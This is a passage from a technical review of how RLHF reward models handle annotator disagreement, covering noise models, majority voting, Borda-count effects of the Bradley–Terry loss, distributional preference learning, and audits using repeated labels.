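With ε = 0.1, this moves the gap in the example from 0.85 to 1.10. Label smoothing with the same ε moves it to 0.66. Two developers could therefore both report allowing for 10% label noise, though one had widened the gaps and the other had narrowed them. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, so the corrected gap for this pair could be anywhere from 0.96 to 1.61. At 50% the denominator is zero, because the labels carry no information.

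In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of an error falls from 50% at a tie to 2% at a score gap of 4. Fitting estimates the gaps between scores from how often these errors occur. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also makes simulated errors more likely on close comparisons, and calls this more realistic than flipping every label with the same probability.

Experiments suggest that reward models can tolerate a fair amount of random error in their labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with 25% random labels scored 80.4% on a public benchmark, close to its score without added noise. With 50% random labels it scored 75.7%. Wu found that accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped. But accuracy does not measure the size of the fitted reward gaps, which shrink because random flips pull every observed share towards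 50%. The average gap halved at a flip rate of about 16% in a small reward model and 33% in a larger one.

Which pairs are mislabeled also matters. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. This test probably exaggerates the danger from close pairs, since real annotators would label many of them correctly.

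More flexible models let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes that annotators share a Bradley–Terry judgement, which is then flipped with a probability that depends on the prompt and responses. The labels for one pair can't separate the two steps, so the method has to learn the flip rate from patterns across pairs.

Pan and colleagues take a related approach, leaving out labels that conflict with those of similar examples. Using error-detection software, they also estimated the noise in five public datasets at between 1.4% and 47.8%. If nearly half the labels in a dataset really were random flips, the dataset would be almost worthless for training. These figures do not measure error alone, because the software can't distinguish mistakes from unusual preferences.

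### Voting before training

When several people have labelled each pair of responses, a developer can train on the majority vote. If each annotator independently picks the better response 70% of the time, a majority vote among three annotators is right 78% of the time, among five 84%, and among eleven 92%.

In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) prove that no other way of combining labels beats majority vote when both answers are equally common and all annotators have the same error rate, below 50%. Preference data can easily meet the first condition, because if the order of the responses is shuffled, the first is the better one about half the time. If annotators differ in reliability, the best rule weights each vote by the log odds that the annotator is right. One annotator who is right 90% of the time then counts for slightly more than five who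 are each right 60% of the time.

The probability that the majority is right can differ from its vote share. If there is one right answer and annotators err independently, a 70–30 vote for A makes it practically certain that A is better. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) studied 39 datasets labelled by people and found that vote shares were underconfident when read as probabilities, while methods that estimate each annotator's reliability were overconfident. The researchers could check calibration against reference answers, which preference pairs usually lack.

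Voting also inflates the fitted scores. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove in a simplified model that fitting to the majority of m labels stretches the scores roughly in proportion to √m, while fitting to every label keeps the right scale. In the 70–30 example, panels of five would choose A 84% of the time, which raises the gap from 0.85 to 1.64. Rescaling all the scores can't fully undo the stretching because it is uneven. The gap grows by a factor of 1.9 for a pair that splits 55–45 and 2.2 for one that splits 90–10. If all 100 annotators vote together, the training data contains one label for A and doesn't record that 30 people disagreed.

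But voting is more robust. Cheng and colleagues show that when the assumed noise model is wrong, for instance because annotators differ in reliability, majority votes can recover the direction of preference more precisely than the full set of labels can. Voting therefore suits a developer who cares mainly about which response is better and knows little about the noise.

### The practical case for one score

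Policy training needs one number for each response. A developer who fits separate scores for different groups of people still has to combine them or train several policies. A single score is also easier to inspect. An auditor can sort responses by it, read those at the top and notice, for example, that they are all long. With ten scores, the auditor would have to do this ten times and then examine the rule that combines them.

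Learning one score can also take little feedback. If errors are random, they tend to cancel over similar pairs, so a developer can spend the budget on more pairs instead of more labels for each pair. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough to learn most of the robotics and game tasks. But those tasks had definite goals that one or two sentences could describe, which left the contractors little to disagree about.

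These advantages are reasons to use an aggregated score. They would remain even if much of the disagreement were real, so they are not evidence that the annotators who disagreed with it were mistaken.

### Removing error without forcing agreement

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, separate disagreement that developers should remove from disagreement they should keep. They define noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label, such as variation caused by a lapse of attention or a misreading of unclear guidelines. They consider disagreement signal when the task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experiences.

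Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a scale of subjectivity. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so anyone who differs has made a mistake. Classifying images has clear rules but some ambiguous cases. Identifying sexist or political language depends on personal judgement, and Kraus and Kroll expect reasonable people to differ. A single preference label can mix these kinds of judgement. For example, an annotator comparing two answers about how long an egg takes to set may consider both whether the time is correct, which is a matter of fact, and whether a two-word answer is pleasantly brief, which is a matter of taste.

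To reduce error, Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions, training with practice rounds, and short tasks that don't tire people. They also advise running a small pilot and checking whether the instructions caused any disagreements. In their own study, they excluded the six of 86 participants who failed a control question.

They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They describe a UCLA project that classified television programmes by violence and focused on getting its annotators to agree. It ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. In their own study, the 80 remaining participants judged whether questions called for subjective or value-based answers. Even after training and the attention check, their agreement was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect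 agreement.

### What holders of this view need to show

If disagreement comes from mistakes, it should fall when developers remove the causes of those mistakes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that clarifying vague instructions for classifying political texts substantially reduced disagreement between people. But the task did not involve preferences, and they argue that any usable set of instructions leaves some ambiguity. Instructions can also produce agreement by changing the question. Annotators told always to choose the shorter answer would agree about the eggs whatever they preferred. A fair test would clarify the question without telling annotators which answer to choose.

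Discarding outlying labels and the most contested tasks, as Wang and colleagues did, raises agreement whatever the cause of the disagreement, so high agreement after filtering is not evidence for the noise view. *HelpSteer3-Preference* follows the same procedure and says that annotators may disagree strongly because they missed something important, which fits the noise view, or because the task was "overly subjective", which does not.

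Repeated labelling is a better test if the same people do it. Suppose each of the 100 annotators judges A and B five times, with enough time in between to forget, and the developer records each person's most frequent answer. If the noise is random and independent each time, the share favouring A should rise from 70% to about 84%. If 70 annotators firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, it will stay at 70%. New panels of annotators can't distinguish these cases, because most panels would choose A in both.

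The repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* show that some disagreement is noise of this kind, at least for ten people. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that some preferences remain "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" even with structured annotation protocols, so the noise view probably doesn't hold for every pair.

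## The view that disagreement is information

If some preferences vary from person to person, a label reflects the annotator as well as the responses. People who regard disagreement as information argue that the usual fitting loss doesn't separate these two influences. The resulting reward model gives one ranking for everybody, and its scores don't show whose preferences that ranking follows.

### Hidden context

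Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model. This includes who the annotator was and, if a developer merges helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels, which instruction the annotator followed. It also covers momentary errors, so it includes the noise view as a special case. Hidden context can change with each judgement, as lapses of attention do, or stay much the same, as an annotator's income does.

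Their main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. No annotator makes a mistake, but the labels favour leaving the grant out, so the trained chatbot mentions it less. Most customers benefit slightly, while the students who depended on the advice lose a great deal.

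### Why fitting one score amounts to a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved how the usual loss ranks responses when there is hidden context. They assume unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. The model then ranks the responses by Borda count, which here means a response's average chance of beating the alternatives. With n responses,

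BC(A) = (1/n) × the sum of P(A over C) over all n responses C

where P(A over C) is the share of labels favouring A, and A counts as beating itself half the time. The proof takes three steps:

1. When A meets C, the average push on A's score is P(A over C) − σ(r(A) − r(C)), the observed share minus the predicted one. At the minimum of the loss, these pushes add up to zero for every response.
2. A's average observed win rate therefore equals its average predicted win rate. Writing G(t) for the average of σ(t − r(C)) over all responses C, this means that BC(A) = G(r(A)).
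3. G is the same function for every response, and it always increases. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

A penalty on squared scores adds another increasing term, so the order stays the same.

With only two responses, the Borda count follows the majority. Suppose 60% of people find A slightly better than B, with utilities of 1 and 0, and 40% find A much worse, with utilities of −10 and 0. A might be a joke that most people mildly enjoy and the rest find deeply offensive. If everyone picks the response they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and leads by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in fitted reward. But A's mean utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4, compared with 0 for B.

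This example works only if people choose without error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers A by 1 picks it only 73% of the time, while someone who prefers B by 10 almost always picks B. A would then win about 44% of comparisons, and the fitted model would rank B first. Random error gives strong preferences some extra weight, but not always enough to outweigh a majority with a mild preference. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of people prefer A by 1, and A wins at least 51% of noisy comparisons however strongly the other 30% prefer B.

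With three or more responses, the fitted order can contradict the mean even when the majority agrees with the mean on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with these utilities, again with error-free choices:

| Response | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Mean utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
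| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

X has the highest mean and beats each rival in 60% of their comparisons. The fitted model still ranks Y first, because Y beats Z 90% of the time. If the developer had never sampled Z, X would have come first.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) looked for this dependence on sampling in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer and calculated the Borda counts. In 306 questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the ranking, and in 136 it could change the top answer. These were simulated comparisons of survey answers, so these proportions may differ for chatbot responses.

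The Borda count is sometimes a reasonable rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it gives the same order as mean utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. They also point out that it gives extreme utilities less weight than a mean does. That hurts the students who need grants, but it limits the influence of a small group with extreme demands.

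### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which replaces the single score with a probability distribution meant to describe how a response's value varies with hidden context. The distribution does not represent uncertainty from a shortage of data, so more labels need not make it narrower.

In one version, the model predicts a mean m and a variance v for each response and treats the scores as normally distributed. If the annotator chose A over B, the loss is

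loss = −log Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher and both variances are 1, the predicted chance of choosing A is 76%. If both variances are 4, it is 64%. One pair cannot show whether the means are close or the variances large, so fitting has to rely on patterns across many comparisons. A contested response loses to poor rivals, and beats excellent ones, more often than its mean alone would predict.

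The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. The predicted chance that A beats B is the probability that A's score is higher, plus half the probability that the two scores tie.

The measure of hidden context is

r² = variance of the means across responses / (that variance + average variance within a response)

If the responses' means have a variance of 3 and the variance around each mean averages 1, r² is 0.75. The model attributes the remaining quarter of the variation to hidden context. That quarter includes annotators' errors as well as lasting differences between them.

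For their main experiment, the researchers used an Anthropic dataset in which some labels favour the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Merging the two parts should have turned the instruction given to annotators into hidden context. But most prompts in the harmlessness part had been chosen to provoke bad behaviour, so the reward models could predict the instruction from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the original standard instead, its labels matched the human ones 63% of the time.

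They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. For the cautious scores, they took the first percentile of each predicted distribution instead of its mean.

| Reward model | Labels used | Ranked the harmful response first | Accuracy on helpfulness |
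|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious categorical score ranked 25 harmful responses first, compared with 47 for the single score fitted to the same data. The improvement came from the caution, since both distributional models did worse than the single score when their means were used to rank responses. Nobody trained a policy on any of these scores, so the experiment does not show whether a policy would have learned to produce other harmful responses that score highly.

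The measure r² also fell when the researchers merged the data. In the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for both together. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. An auditor can compare datasets using the same version but cannot apply a fixed threshold, because 0.53 came from merged data in one version and from harmlessness alone in the other.

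Scoring responses cautiously also means choosing whose objections matter. Using a low percentile of the scores suits disputes about harm, but it penalizes any response with widely spread scores, which may include one that a minority badly needs.

### What anonymous pairs cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when choices are error-free, no method can always recover mean utility from anonymous pairs, so replacing the Borda count would not guarantee it. Suppose everyone values A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so its mean is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its mean is −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so any method must give them the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them.

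Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two responses and two types of annotator, no method can be sure of learning the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators. Noisy choices contain some information about strength of preference, but not enough to guarantee the correct ranking. The result covers any choice model in which the chance of preferring a response varies continuously with the reward gap, including Bradley–Terry.

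The 70–30 version of the joke example shows why. If 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 10, A wins 51.2% of comparisons, even though people prefer B by 2.3 on average. A also wins 51.2% of comparisons if everyone prefers it by 0.05. Even unlimited anonymous labels on this pair could not distinguish the two cases, although the average favours B in the first and A in the second.

Reward models are normally fitted by minimising an average loss over anonymous pairs. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method that does this can reliably estimate how much reward gaps vary between types. This limits what predicted distributions can show. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, distributional models correctly gave wider distributions to the responses that hidden context affected. But the width depends partly on the assumed shape of the distributions, so it is better evidence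 of which responses are contested than of how strongly people differ.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that each person makes one noisy choice between two responses. The mix of annotator types cannot be identified from these choices, however many people take part. For example, if half the population has certain weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every pair splits 50–50. The split would be the same if all the weights were doubled or if everyone were indifferent.

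This counterexample is unusually symmetrical. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that the win rates nearly always determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types if there are at least five responses. The exceptions have measure zero, so a population drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never be one. Counting equations and unknowns helps explain the threshold of five. With n responses, there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates and 2n − 1 unknowns (n − 1 relative scores for each type, plus the size of one group). Five responses therefore give ten equations for nine unknowns, while four give six equations for seven.

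The theorem is compatible with the impossibility result, which rules out only a guarantee that holds for every population. It offers little practical help because Zhang and colleagues assume exactly two types and exact win rates for every pair, and a dataset with one label per pair cannot supply those rates. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), many related questions about mixtures remain open.

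*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility a method can lose because of the missing information. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a worst case in which the best possible average utility is at least about β/2 times what the method achieves. With β = 5, the method then achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average. For large β, RLHF's worst-case ratio is at least twice as large, and it can grow exponentially with β when the policy has to stay close to its starting point.

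Some of that extra loss is avoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback stays within the β/2 limit. This method uses no scores and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. These results describe worst cases, so they don't predict the loss for an ordinary group of annotators.

### Remedies and the data they need

The proposed remedies either make further assumptions about people or collect more than anonymous pairs:

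| Remedy | Extra data | What it can recover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | None | Which responses are contested | Width depends on assumptions |
| A loss that counts agreements | None | Order of mean utilities | Assumes symmetrical differences |
| Linked labels | Two labels from each person | Approximate variation between people | Corrects the average only partly |
| Labels from every type | Each type's label on every pair | Average reward | Uses only unanimous pairs |
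| A model for each group | Known groups, or many labels per person | Each group's preferences | Less data for each model |
| Choices among three responses | A third response in each comparison | The mix of preferences | Proof assumes a linear reward |

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues is the loss that counts agreements. Developers fit scores that agree with as many labels as possible and ignore the size of the gap. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the mean, the majority on each pair favours the response with the higher mean, so this method recovers the right order. In simulations with artificial annotators calibrated to real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The ICML version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, in which the estimator also predicted preferences more accurately than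 the standard method. But a small group with very strong feelings makes the spread lopsided, and in the 70–30 example the sign estimator would still rank A first.

Linked labels, which the developer knows came from the same person, help because people with settled preferences answer consistently. If everyone shares the same preferences and errors are independent, the chance that one person picks A twice is the square of the chance of picking it once. Any excess over the square comes from differences between people. Shirali and colleagues use this excess to estimate the variance between types of people and correct the predicted preferences. The correction is approximate, but it needs only pairs of linked labels.

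If every pair has a label from every annotator type, fitting only to the unanimous pairs gives an exact way to find the average reward gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one type prefers A to B are e raised to its reward gap. Multiplying these odds across types gives the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B, which are e raised to the sum of the gaps. The fit therefore recovers the sum, and dividing by the number of types gives the average. If two equally common types have gaps of 1 and −10, the sum is −9, so B correctly wins nearly every unanimous comparison.

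This is an odd outcome for the view that disagreement is information, because the method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains a policy directly on such data must also discard those pairs to find the best policy reliably. In their test with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the researchers kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison leaves out the cost of the discarded labels.

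Developers can avoid this waste by fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the scores. If they don't know the types, they can infer them from each person's choices. Chidambaram and colleagues start with a guess about who belongs to which type, fit a policy for each type, use the policies to revise the guess, and repeat. They tested the method on 1,500 simulated people from four countries, each of whom answered 32 survey questions. Using this method instead of one policy for everybody raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain and from 75.4% to 76.7% for Pakistan, but lowered it slightly for Indonesia and Mexico.

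Asking people to choose among three responses can reveal the mix of preferences even if each person answers only once. Suppose three responses range from very formal to very casual. Half the population gives them utilities of −2, 0 and 2, and the other half gives them 2, 0 and −2. Votes on every pair split 50–50, as they would if nobody had a preference. But when choosing among all three, only 12% of people would pick the middle response, compared with 33% if nobody had a preference.

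Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics to show that this works in general if there are unlimited people, the reward is linear in known features, those features vary enough, and people's tastes are independent of the responses they see. In a simulation with two opposed personalities and a third, having people choose among three responses raised accuracy for the opposed pair from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. Accuracy for the third fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models given each person's type reached 71% to 77%, so three-way choices recovered only part of the missing information.

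### The cost, and who decides

A fair objection is that most of these remedies need more data, and that someone must still decide how to combine the preferences they recover. The extra work varies a great deal. Keeping an anonymous code for each annotator requires no new labels if each person already judges several pairs. Showing annotators a third response gives them more to read but doesn't require another annotator.

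Training a separate model for each group leaves each model with less data, but the resulting drop in performance may be modest for large groups. Dividing 300,000 comparisons equally among ten groups would reduce each model's achievable gain by about 10%, according to the scaling rule in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. That rule comes from experiments with a single artificial annotator, and it is less reassuring for a group that makes up 1% of the dataset or is missing from it.

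These remedies require the developer to choose an aggregation rule, but fitting a single score already applies one. It combines people's preferences by Borda count, with a result that depends on which responses happened to be in the dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that Borda count can reward dishonesty. For example, annotators who want X to win may rank its strongest rival below a response they like less. Recovering the separate preferences at least lets the developer choose a rule openly and lets others challenge it.

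Shirali and colleagues favour the average across types, partly because each type's scores contain an undetermined constant that can change which type appears worst off. A rule that maximises the lowest score would therefore depend on arbitrary numbers. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each group's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with its own best policy. The constant cancels in that comparison. They choose the policy that minimises the largest regret, and in their four-country simulation this reduced the worst group's regret from 3.18 to 1.73.

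A plain average of fitted scores is not neutral either. Reward gaps are measured in units of annotator noise, so the average would give twice the influence to a group whose answers are half as noisy. Shirali and colleagues accept that choosing a rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight.

The annotators' role can narrow the options for handling disagreement. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that if annotators are applying the developer's own standards, the developer may treat disagreement as noise and overrule them. If they are providing evidence about a fact, a majority vote may be defensible. If they are providing evidence about a community's standards, the developer wants to measure the split itself. If they have authority to decide on the public's behalf, they should be a representative sample,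 and the voting rule needs a moral justification.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions. For the egg question, a developer could take the majority answer from knowledgeable annotators on the cooking time, and keep all the answers from a representative group on whether they like a two-word reply.

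## How an audit can tell noise from real differences

To tell how much disagreement comes from passing errors and how much from lasting differences, an audit must measure how often people contradict themselves and how often they contradict one another. It should therefore have the same people label some pairs twice, a few days apart, and have other people label those pairs too.

### Labelling the same pairs twice

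Suppose again that 70% of labels favour A over B. Two randomly chosen annotators then agree 58% of the time, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. That figure is the same whatever caused the split, but the rate at which people repeat their own answers varies with the cause:

| Cause of the 70–30 split | Two people agree | One person repeats an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A but chooses with random error | 58% | 58% |
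| 75% prefer A, 25% prefer B, and everyone slips 10% of the time | 58% | 82% |
| 70% prefer A, 30% prefer B, and nobody slips | 58% | 100% |

When people slip 10% of the time, they disagree with each other 42% of the time and with themselves 18% of the time. Random error accounts for 18/42, or 43%, of the disagreement between people, and lasting differences account for the other 57%. The same calculation works for averages over many pairs, as long as both averages come from the same pairs.

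This calculation assumes that a person's errors on the two occasions are independent. Annotators who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, which is why *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* hid participants' earlier choices. With only 75 repeats, its estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The study also has no second person's label to compare, because participants judged responses based on their own queries and memories.

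An audit could have two annotators label each of 300 pairs twice, which would require 1,200 labels and reduce the margin to about five points. MultiPref, a public dataset, has four labels for each of 10,000 pairs, more than thirty times as many. Yet papers on language processing rarely report whether annotators agree with themselves, according to *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), which argues for measuring this as well as agreement between people. One exception is *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of which actions people want a robot to take in a given scene. It estimates the quality of people's labels from how consistently they repeat their own answers, and doesn't count differences between participants as errors.

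Developers who have no repeated labels can look for indirect signs of real differences between annotators. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) used language models to predict an annotator's judgements from examples of earlier judgements. With eight examples, the predictions were about four percentage points better when the examples came from the same annotator than when they came from other people. This suggests that individual differences are real but modest. However, the predictions were poor, and on harmlessness they were slightly worse than always guessing the annotator's most common answer, so a better predictor might find larger differences.

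Another test, in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), withholds one annotator's label and checks whether strong preferences among the others predict it. This can show that ratings of strength contain information, but not whether strong ratings come from a larger quality difference or from less noise.

### When consistency misleads

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who contradicted themselves in two public datasets of ratings out of 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of ratings of prompts that differed only in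 wording were more than 30 points apart.

These results support the noise view, but the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who keeps only consistent annotators might therefore be selecting strict ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

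Repeated labels can show that a disagreement between annotators is lasting, but an audit has to look at their reasons to learn whether they differ in values. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will repeat their answers, yet clearer instructions might remove the disagreement. An annotator who wrongly believes that boiling an egg for three minutes gives a firm yolk will also make the same mistake twice.

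### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined why annotators disagree in two datasets. In MultiPref, 189 annotators compared responses directly. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and roughly 1,000 annotators, three to five annotators scored both responses in each pair for helpfulness. The researchers used the individual labels, including those for the most contested HelpSteer2 pairs, which the published dataset omits.

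A pair counted as contested if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

The researchers developed ten categories of cause from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of them then categorised another 50 pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

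| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
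| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. Factors such as length, complexity and vague prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Those in the errors category are better explained as noise, since one annotator may miss a false statement that another notices.

But the researchers inferred these causes by reading the responses, and no annotator labelled the same pair twice. A person who prefers the shorter answer today might prefer the longer one next week. The researchers also categorised only contested pairs, so the shares don't show whether differences in length are rarer where annotators agree. The study is good evidence that contested pairs usually give people something reasonable to disagree about, but weaker evidence that the same people would disagree in the same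 way again.

### How reward models and benchmarks treat contested pairs

A reward model fitted to majority labels doesn't reveal which pairs are contested. Zhang and colleagues fitted one to HelpSteer2 scores by regression. Its average reward gap was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. Where annotators had strong preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for a clear win than for a tie.

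They then tested whether small gaps could at least flag the contested pairs. Given one strongly contested pair and one agreed pair, guessing would identify the contested one half the time. Choosing the pair with the smaller gap was right only 40% to 49% of the time, depending on the reward model and dataset. Fitting to every label instead of the majority label did not help, although in principle the usual loss then gives evenly split pairs a gap of zero. This is probably because a reward model has to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree about a new pair.

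Models that predict a distribution of scores did better, identifying the contested pair up to 62% of the time in MultiPref and 65% in HelpSteer2, with little or no loss of accuracy. They are still too unreliable at this to replace collecting several labels for each pair.

Contested prompts also distort benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs annotators disagreed on, about as often as in pairs where they agreed. Zhang and colleagues used one of their distributional models to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. On 21 of the top 50, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred compliance. In six cases, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear prompt, and it lost in five of them.

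A model deliberately trained to refuse or ask questions on prompts where people disagree will score lower. Zhang and colleagues recommend evaluating general ability only on prompts where people agree. An audit should still report the contested prompts separately, because they show whose preferences the model follows.

### Testing whether a reward model can follow one person

If differences between people are real, a reward model given information about a user should be able to predict that user's preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" response that followed the list and a "rejected" response that deliberately avoided it. Human raters scored the chosen responses about 4.9 out of 5 for following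 the list and the rejected ones about 1.5.

The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash itself, got 72% to 76% of pairs right across the three subject areas. When it also had the user's list, it got 98% to 99% right.

However, the main test gave the models no information about the user, so these scores mostly measure how far general preferences overlap with personal ones. The raters also judged the rejected responses 0.4 to 0.7 points less helpful, so a model could often choose correctly without knowing the user. When Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions and comments to the prompt, existing reward models scored lower. When a separate model first turned this history into a list of likely wishes, scores recovered and often exceeded the original ones. Reward models seem to be worse at inferring what a person wants than at applying a stated list.

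The near-perfect scores with the list don't settle the dispute about noise. The pairs were consistent because a language model wrote them to fit the lists, and real users' choices might have been less predictable.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicted how well a policy would do. They used six reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from a small policy, and separately to train that policy by reinforcement learning. A larger language model judged the results against each user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.14.

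The evidence is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. With six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The benchmark identified the best of the six, but the reward model with the lowest benchmark score came second in both policy tests. The reinforcement learning was also unstable. It had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and training with two of the six reward models made the policy worse on average.

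### Disagreement between experts

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiring experts would avoid the problem. Three psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with a shared rubric and discussing their differences. They then rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

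The raters' agreement was still poor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.09 for setting boundaries to 0.30 for active listening, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The raters disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

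The experts clearly had reasons for disagreeing about boundaries. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another considered it enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion could not resolve this unless one expert gave up a defensible clinical position. A more precise rubric could at least separate the factual question of whether a response included the reminder from the question of whether it should have.

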